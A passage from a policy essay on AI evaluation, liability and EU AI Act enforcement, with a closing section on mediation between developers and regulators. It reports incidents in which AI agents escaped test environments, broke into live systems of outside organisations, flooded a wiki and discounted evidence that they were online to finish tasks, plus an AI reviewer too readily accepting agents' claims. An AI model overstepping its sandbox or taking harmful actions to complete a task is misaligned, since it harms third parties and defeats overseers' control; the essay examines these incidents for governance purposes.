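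Secrecy has legal risks too. Bonta made OpenAI's alleged stonewalling part of his case, and a court can treat a failure to test a dangerous product as negligent in itself. A developer weighs r, the risk that follows cooperation, against q, the risk of refusing. Liability for what an evaluator finds raises r, but if judges treat a refusal to test as evidence of negligence, q also rises, and liability can make developers more willing to cooperate. The greater danger is probably that developers will allow the tests but discourage clear written conclusions.

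Investigators may also seek records from evaluators. The FTC plans to send demands to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. There is no sign that METR is among them, but an evaluator's notes and drafts are obvious records to request, and a confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse an evaluator from complying with a subpoena. A cautious developer might therefore require evaluators to leave all their records on its premises.

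### Protecting findings and rewarding audits

American evidence law generally bars a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent before it. OpenAI could therefore tighten its sandboxes without giving Hugging Face an admission of fault. The rule does not protect a report that explains why the old sandboxes failed.

Congress has barred people who sue for damages over an air crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about it, although they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let a plaintiff obtain an agent's logs but not quote the evaluator's opinion about who was at fault. Engineers might then speak more freely with evaluators.

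The comparison has a weakness, because the safety board can demand evidence, while a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose what they see. Full protection would also let the developer ignore an evaluator's warning at little risk, because no court could ever see the report. A better compromise would be for the law to protect a reported flaw for, say, 90 days while the developer fixed it, and allow the report as evidence if the developer did nothing. The developer would have to tell the government about serious dangers immediately, and the protection would not hide facts from people already harmed.

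Another approach would reduce liability for developers that pass an audit. One model is Ohio's legal defence for companies that meet recognised cybersecurity standards. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed something similar for AI. Private bodies would have certified developers, which could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. This would give developers a reason to pay for an audit even if their customers did not care about it.

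The objection is that a weak audit would then be worse than none, because injured people would also lose their claims. The Gujarat experiment showed how lenient auditors can be when companies choose and pay them. An audit that checks a company against its own framework, as in Illinois, would also be too weak to justify immunity. Certification also comes before release, when nobody knows how a model will behave in use.

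A narrower rule would keep most of the incentive. Passing an independent audit could lower the penalties a state may seek, or create a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut. The developer would lose the benefit if it had withheld relevant information from the auditor or failed to address a serious finding, which would give it a reason to disclose even its most embarrassing records.

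## The European Commission's power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over information and open their models to testing. It can begin with a binding demand and fine a company that ignores it, whereas California sued OpenAI after the company largely resisted its subpoena and now has to wait for a court to supervise the exchange of evidence. The AI Office does this work for the Commission, both evaluating models and preparing enforcement. British MPs want to give those two jobs to separate organisations.

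The Commission's powers come from the AI Act and cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Next Web quoted Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin as saying that being based in the US does not exempt a lab. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. California's threshold is ten times higher. The Act sets no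 minimum revenue, so a start-up with one large model can face the heavier duties.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert approved by a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

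Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under California's SB 53, a developer can largely avoid penalties by following a safety plan it wrote itself. Article 55 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires the developer to reduce the risk, so following a weak plan is no defence. But the article does not say how much risk is acceptable, and the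 Commission may have to argue this separately in each case.

### From a conversation to a fine

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91–93) | Ask about tests, safeguards and internal procedures | None, but it cannot fine a company for declining to talk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Require documents and anything else needed to check compliance | It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
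| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate systemic risk |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To order risk reduction, it needs a serious concern that an evaluation has substantiated |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must get a hearing |

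The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 91, 92 or 93. Righini pointed out that refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. The Commission can therefore punish a developer for refusing access without first proving that its model is dangerous. None of the American or British bodies in the earlier sections has a comparable power over model testing.

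The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are reserved for cases where talks are not enough. This approach is close to the enforcement pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model.

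Talks can also end in a settlement. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company a kind of written assurance that CAISI cannot offer and that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not offer Anthropic. However, the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if its information was incomplete, or if the risk changes significantly.

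### What the Commission can ask to see

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access may include everything the provider's employees can reach. By contrast, METR could not search OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face or ask the main model any questions.

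The provider may not add technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be and how many queries it must handle, so the provider cannot meet its obligation with a connection too slow for the tests.

The Commission can order the provider to switch off any logging that would record its tests. Otherwise the provider could train its next model on the questions, or see which weakness the testers had found and prepare its defence. But logs are useful for detecting intruders and for settling disputes over what the testers did. The regulation allows the order only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

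Asking for weights creates a security risk, because anyone who stole the Commission's copy could run the model as easily as someone who stole the provider's. The Commission would be wise to leave the weights on the provider's computers when testers can do the same work there.

The Commission may appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list that the call creates, by ordinary public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

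These rules address the concern that developers choose their own examiners. But the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually worked with the companies that make them. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo Research has one with OpenAI. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applies the rules strictly, it may have to choose people with less experience.

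### Emergency orders and rights of defence

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was just as fast, but he cited a national security threat without details. A company that received an interim order from the Commission would know which duty it had allegedly breached.

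A provider might still challenge the emergency power itself. The regulation relies on two clauses of the Act that let the Commission set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. It can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file unredacted, provided they do not show it to the company.

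The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A developer therefore gains little by stalling, although the model will probably be obsolete long before the deadline.

### How large a fine can be

The ceiling for a provider with worldwide annual turnover T is:

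maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same rule. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €900 million. If turnover is €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
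|---|---|---|---|
| €200m | €6m | €15m | 7.5% |
| €500m | €15m | €15m | 3% |
| €30bn | €900m | €900m | 3% |

Suppose the larger company sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine if it refuses and no chance if it complies. Under the formula D ≤ (q − r)L, it would then spend up to €450 million on complying. With the same probabilities, a $1 million fine under California's law would justify spending only $500,000.

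The actual fine may be lower than the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious and how long the breach was, and what is proportionate. If the company expects a fine of a twentieth of the maximum, or €45 million, it would spend only €22.5 million. It may then worry more about the Commission's power to restrict sales. A developer that earns €6 billion a year in Europe would lose about €500 million of revenue for each month that its models are off the market.

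### Anthropic's test-environment incidents

The first test of these powers arose from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and from similar incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude had got into the live systems of three organisations. The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target to find a hidden piece of text.

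Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, had supplied the test environment. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without safeguards against hacking.

The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's review, and METR had found that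 an AI reviewer too readily accepted the claims of the agents it was examining.

Anthropic first described the incidents as an "operational failure". By September, The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reported, its explanation also covered the models' conduct. Claude had discounted evidence that it was on the live internet and been willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish its task. METR agreed to investigate for eight weeks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic would let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with METR.

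The missed transcripts also matter for the Commission, because a company can answer a request for information honestly and still be wrong if it doesn't know what its agents have done. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to search harder, but it still can't hand over records that nobody thought to look for.

### The first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites a Euronews report.

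The requests were part of a larger first round in late August. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked leading developers about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks.

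Companies that had kept talking to the AI Office thus had a better chance of avoiding a formal demand. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission also did not send its security questions to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. This gives developers a reason to cooperate early, a reason that the American order against Anthropic's models had weakened.

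The Commission did not name any recipients at first. On 9 October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A month later she said in Lisbon that the companies had replied and the AI Office was studying the answers.

She added that on Friday 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but these did not give an overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

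OpenAI's record explains some of that frustration. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. Over two months in the spring, other OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, after Reuters exposed it. The company later filed a report with the AI Office, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

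On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had sent its questions about the incidents in October, not November. As of early December the Commission had not announced any finding that either company broke the law, or any demand for access to a model under Article 92.

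### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they are on the market or in service, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" excludes testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company brings something to market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

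An official explained anonymously that the Commission will not police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and notes that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

The text gives the Commission some support. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a working company is certainly operating in the real world, even if the developer argues that it meant to test in a sealed environment. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from development, which would mean little if the duty began only at launch. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

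The Commission might avoid most of the dispute by starting with any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Some of the models involved were products, or were about to be. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July, days before the attack. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model. This approach would leave aside the unreleased model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, where the law is least clear and the danger is probably greatest.

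A court might also refuse to let the Commission impose fines for the known incidents, because they happened before the article on fines took effect on 2 August. The Commission could answer that a failure to report an incident, or to fix its cause, continued after that date.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not cover the research phase and leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the internal market. A broad exemption for research could let a developer avoid supervision by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use. Under the Commission's reading,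 however, a company that faces a large fine for a loss of control may run fewer tests with the safeguards removed.

### What signing the Code of Practice gains a company

Article 55 sets out what providers must achieve but gives little detail about how. The Code of Practice provides that detail, and companies can use their adherence to it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

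Signing therefore lowers D, because the company does not have to work out its own way to comply. Signing should also lower r. In return, signatories accept specific obligations, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether companies meet these obligations, and might restrict a model's internet access until they do. Specific obligations can also leave gaps. The Code's reporting deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

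Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the parts on copyright. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists the signatories but refers to xAI as X.

xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter is the easier one to accept. Large developers already publish safety frameworks, whereas copyright rules could affect what they train on and what they owe to publishers. Meta's refusal shows that the promised benefits were not worth much to every company, at least in the year before the Commission could fine anyone. Meta did not escape the Act by refusing, since Article 55 applies to its most capable models whether it signs or not.

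If the Commission goes ahead as Bloomberg expects, the first two companies to face formal proceedings over safety will both be signatories. Signing should not excuse a serious failure, and their incidents were among the worst known. But Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission scrutinizes signatories most closely and leaves Meta alone, other companies will wonder what they gain by signing. The Commission could address this by demanding the same evidence from Meta and verifying more of it than it would for signatories.

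### Access to Mythos before and after the powers began

The new powers may have helped the Commission even before they took effect. In spring 2026 it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI offered access to a new model of its own, and a Commission spokesman publicly contrasted that offer with Anthropic's position, as KFGO reported in May. Regnier warned that once the powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic agreed to share the model in June.

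Anthropic seems to have conceded in June because the Commission could have demanded the same thing in August. OpenAI's offer probably also contributed, because it made Anthropic look uncooperative. The two pressures are hard to separate, and both came from outside the AI Office's testing teams.

Then the US government's export-control order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the EU had to wait months before it could test Mythos. An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. The deepest access in Regulation 2026/1755, to model weights, may be the easiest for the US government to block, because American export law applies most clearly to weights. A developer that received a European order to hand over weights and an American order not to would have to violate one of them. Testing on the developer's own computers might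 avoid some of the conflict, but Lutnick's order also covered that kind of use.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has broad powers but a modest staff. In June Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The New Indian Express put the total at around 125 in October. The figures may cover different groups, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

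METR spent six days on the transcripts from a single incident, with AI agents doing most of the analysis. The Commission has more than 30 companies to question, and several of them have millions of transcripts. It can hire experts and ask companies to search their own records, but its own staff still have to notice when an answer is incomplete. Benifei and Pandit both want the AI Office to have more technical staff.

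A single engineer who knows which transcripts matter could save the AI Office months of work by telling it where to look. AP reported that the Commission can interview companies' staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That is useful at a time when OpenAI has dismissed researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

### Trade threats and court challenges

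The Commission also has to be willing to accept the political consequences of a fine. In July it fined Google €890 million, nearly the maximum for an AI developer with a turnover of €30 billion, under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened substantial tariffs. A developer might conclude that the Commission would not risk the same reaction over AI. If the developer then lowered its estimate of the chance of a €900 million fine from 50% to 10%, the most it would spend on complying would fall from €450 million to €90 million.

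The Google case can also support the opposite conclusion, because the Commission imposed that fine despite months of American complaints. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until about February to show it is serious.

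A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Such cases often take years. The Commission has more at stake in the first case than any single company does, because a ruling that the research exemption covers escaped agents would weaken its position against every developer. Companies also have reasons to avoid court, since a ruling against them would settle the question for all their future tests. Both sides might prefer binding commitments, such as stronger isolation for hacking tests and a fixed deadline for reporting escapes. Such commitments would make Europeans safer sooner than a lawsuit would, but would leave the scope of the law unsettled.

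### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer that finds the rules too burdensome can launch elsewhere first or stay out of the EU market altogether. The release figures Smith cited in the British debate suggest that some developers already do this, though not necessarily because of the AI Act.

A threat to leave the European market is most believable from a small company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €200 million makes a profit of €3 million a year in Europe. If complying costs €5 million a year, it will leave. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion might earn a quarter of it in Europe at a 30% profit margin, making a profit of €2.25 billion a year there. The maximum fine is less than half of that, so the developer would be unlikely to leave to avoid one. It is much more likely to withhold one model from Europe for a few months, which would affect European customers before it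 affected the company.

Pandit pointed to a related weakness in the power to restrict a model. A provider can tell the Commission that it has shut the model down and replaced it, but the new model may have the same faults. An order that names one model can therefore soon lose its value. A binding commitment about how a company isolates its tests would also cover the next model.

A model withheld from European customers can still reach European computers. No one in Germany had bought the agents that occupied the German-language wiki. If a developer never put such a model on the EU market, the Commission would have to base any demand for an explanation on its disputed reading of the research exemption or on the company's other products in Europe.

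## Whether an evaluation body can mediate

The European Commission and a developer may both prefer to agree on binding commitments rather than await a court ruling. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department talked daily until the company got its models back. The two sides usually deal with each other directly in such talks, but an evaluation body could help as a mediator, a third party that helps others reach an agreement but cannot impose one. AISI and METR seem suited to this because they understand the technology and are used to having no power. But most research on mediation concerns wars and crises between states, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

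### Three roles, and where a mediator's influence comes from

*International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) draws on eight case studies, from Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 to the work of the Red Cross, and describes three roles that mediators play. A communicator carries messages, including concessions that a party could not offer directly without looking weak. A formulator proposes terms the parties have not thought of. A manipulator changes the parties' incentives by offering or withholding rewards, or by supporting one side.

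An evaluation body could do some of each. It could find out privately which of a regulator's demands matter most, suggest a limited release that neither side had considered, or offer its own testers to shorten a delay.

A mediator has influence mainly because the parties need a way out that they cannot find alone. In Zartman and Touval's cases, this need mattered more than rewards or threats. The mediator could make the parties more aware of it but could not create it. The parties also did not insist that the mediator be impartial. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Tehran hostage crisis because Algeria could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. A party that resents a mediator's threats may stop accepting the mediation.

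Research summarised by Peace Science Digest separates "capability" leverage, which comes from material rewards and threats, from "credibility" leverage, which comes from information, knowledge of the dispute and evident commitment to the process. AISI and METR mostly have credibility leverage.

### When the parties are ready to settle

Zartman argues that parties settle when neither can win outright and the stalemate hurts both. He calls such a conflict "ripe". In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari helped rebels and the government reach a peace agreement although he could not pressure either side. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) credits the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains with creating momentum for peace, which Ahtisaari then helped turn into an agreement.

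A developer that can release its model at any time is not in a stalemate with the regulator. It may be willing to talk, because it loses nothing by talking and the regulator's position weakens once the model is out. A power to delay the release creates a stalemate, because the developer then loses sales while the dispute lasts, and the regulator risks losing in court or depriving public bodies of a useful product.

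The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, advises mediators to stay out if the conflict is not ripe for mediation or their sponsor lacks commitment, resources or credibility. A developer could also use the talks to stall. To guard against this, an evaluation body could agree to mediate only if the developer promises not to release the model during the talks, and could limit the talks to, say, ten days.

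### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it, although it was true. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains this kind of failure with a model in which the mediator can only pass on information, and lying carries no penalty in itself.

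Two sides are dividing 100 points. The first side holds 60 and would rather keep them than fight, while the second holds 40 and might fight for more. A fight would on average leave the first side with 40 points and the second with 60, before subtracting each side's cost of fighting. The first side's cost is 30. The second side's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 40, and only the second side knows it. If that cost is below 20, the second side would rather fight than accept the present division.

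The first side makes one offer, and the second either accepts it or fights. A higher offer makes a fight less likely but may give the second side more points than it would have settled for. Without more information, the first side's best offer is 55 points, which leaves a 12.5% chance of a fight.

A mediator now joins the two sides and gets a hint about whether the second side would fight for more than its 40 points. The hint is right 60% of the time. The first side cannot see the hint and hears only what the mediator chooses to say. If it trusts the mediator, it offers 58 points when told that the second side will fight and 50 when told that it will not. The results below follow from Kydd's formulas, using the values in his illustrations.

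| What the hint suggests | What the mediator says | Points offered | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second side would back down | It would back down | 50 | 20% |
| The second side would back down | It would fight | 58 | 3% |
| The second side would fight | It would fight | 58 | 5% |
| The second side would fight | It would back down | 50 | 30% |

Whatever a mediator has learned about the second side's intentions, it can make a fight less likely by telling the first side that the second would fight. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say this, so the first side will ignore it. A mediator who favours the second side has even more reason to exaggerate. Haig faced this problem because he sympathised with Britain. But a mediator who doesn't want the first side to concede needlessly has a reason to admit when the second side is bluffing, so the first side can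 also believe that mediator's warnings.

The mediator's bias has to be the right size. If a fight would hurt the mediator as much as the first side, the mediator must value the first side's points between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as highly as the first side does. A less biased mediator would exaggerate the danger, while a more biased one would hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

In this example, an honest mediator doesn't reduce the average chance of a fight, although Kydd concludes that mediation reduces conflict. The chance is 20% after one hint and 5% after the other. The hints are equally likely, so the average is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The first side still benefits, because it makes its larger offers when it is more likely to need them. With other values, the average chance of a fight can fall or rise.

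The model also covers only one conversation. A mediator that expects to work with the same parties again could lose its reputation by exaggerating, so even a neutral mediator may have reason to be honest. Kydd cites a study of crises from 1918 to 1988 in which challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally, as his theory predicts. He acknowledges that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats as well as information.

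### An evaluator thought to favour one side

In a dispute over a release, the developer usually has to decide how much to concede to a regulator that may or may not fight. If an evaluator known for favouring safety says the regulator is willing to fight, the developer will suspect the evaluator of wanting the delay for its own reasons. An evaluator that favours neither side but is known to want a deal has the same problem. The developer would more readily believe someone who dislikes delays, such as a former industry executive.

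The reverse is true when someone has to warn the regulator. If a developer really would go to court or withhold its model from the country, the regulator has more reason to believe a warning from an evaluator that worries about AI risk than from one close to industry. That evaluator could also help persuade campaigners and legislators to accept a compromise. Because an evaluator's reputation limits whom it can persuade, two mediators with opposite leanings might do better than one neutral mediator.

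Kydd adds that good mediators are rare because people who know one side well tend to adopt its views. CAISI is well placed to know what the Commerce Department intends, but it belongs to the department, so a developer may treat its warnings as part of the department's bargaining.

A developer that doubts a reported jailbreak can try it, but it cannot check a statement about someone's intentions that way. An evaluator can therefore convince a developer about its model even when nobody would take the evaluator's word about the regulator's intentions. The regulator can demonstrate its own resolve, for instance by showing the developer an order that is ready to sign.

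### Evidence from international crises

Mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count cited by Fey and Ramsay. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) used data on crises from 1918 to 2001 to compare styles that closely match Zartman and Touval's three roles. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and whether the crisis eased. Facilitation, the lightest style, did the most to bring about a lasting reduction in tension. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments, in which mediation shortened crises and left the participants more satisfied.

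Agreements reached with a mediator's help may not last. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008), which studies crises from 1918 to 2001, argues that a mediator can create artificial incentives to sign, which weaken as the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change. *Power Sharing Provisions and Long-Term Success of Mediation in Internal Conflicts* (Pospieszna and Schneider, 2011) summarises Beardsley's finding as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years and a higher risk later.

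Researchers still dispute this. In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) argue that the theories either do not predict long-term instability or rely on unrealistic assumptions. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepts that lighter mediation helps stability less than he first reported, but says that Ruhe and Volg misstate some of his theory.

All such comparisons are difficult because parties choose when to accept a mediator. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, gives the example of the 1978 Camp David talks, often credited to President Carter. Egypt's president had visited Jerusalem the year before, so peace was already within reach when Carter stepped in. Other parties accept a mediator to buy time, which makes mediation look worse than it is. After accounting for this selection, Beardsley still found that mediation helps, especially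 when well-resourced mediators use every tactic they have and the parties are not stalling.

Beardsley advises reserving heavy pressure for emergencies that put many lives at risk. Outside powers pushed Rwanda's government and rebels into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, but the force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. The accords collapsed, and extremists excluded from the peace process carried out the genocide of 1994. The stakes in a release dispute are rarely comparable, but a developer that signs under pressure may also stop complying once officials turn to something else, so someone has to keep checking its compliance.

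### Negotiated rule-making in the United States

American regulators have tried negotiated rule-making, which is closer to the AI case. Before proposing a rule to the public, an agency brings together companies, campaigners and other affected groups, usually with a professional facilitator, and asks them to agree on the text. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits.

Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly by comparing the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules with rules it made in the ordinary way. The negotiated rules took just under three years on average, and the others took about three years. Opponents challenged half of the agency's dozen negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of its rules in general and about a third of its significant ones.

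A dozen rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, and the agency chose which rules to negotiate. Philip Harter, who had helped design the procedure, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had misclassified some cases and counted minor challenges alongside serious ones. Even so, the figures give little support to the claim that negotiation reduces lawsuits. Groups that took no part in the negotiations can sue, and participants can disagree about whether the final rule matches what they agreed to. Rival companies and advocacy groups could also sue over a deal between a developer and a regulator.

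### Disputed tests and shared restraint

A disputed test result would be the easiest kind of disagreement for an evaluation body to mediate. Suppose AISI gets dangerous answers in 12 of 200 attempts and the developer gets them in 1 of 200. They may have tested different versions of the model or disagreed about what counts as dangerous. A mediator could get them to agree on the version, the questions and the grading standard before anyone repeats the test, then have two experts grade the new answers without knowing which side wrote the questions. AISI could not mediate this dispute because it would be defending its own work, but CAISI or METR might be able to.

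The parties might also agree in advance to accept the new result, which Zartman and Touval would call arbitration. Arbitration suits a factual question, and the parties could still negotiate over what to do about the answer.

Getting rival developers to accept the same restraint is harder. Each may be willing to pause if the others do, but unwilling to say so first. An evaluator could ask each one in confidence how long a shared pause it would prefer, and announce only the shortest answer. If three companies prefer two, four and six weeks, the evaluator announces two. The company that prefers four cannot lengthen the pause by saying six, and could shorten it only by naming less than two weeks. So no company gains by misstating its preference.

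But if one company wants no pause, the agreed pause falls to zero, and the others then need leverage over that company, which a mediator doesn't have. An agreement between rivals to delay their products may also break competition law, so the companies would want approval from the competition authorities first. If they do agree, an evaluation body can check whether each company keeps its word, which an ordinary mediator can't do. Each company may worry more about its rivals cheating than about being inspected itself.

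### A hypothetical negotiation over a delayed release

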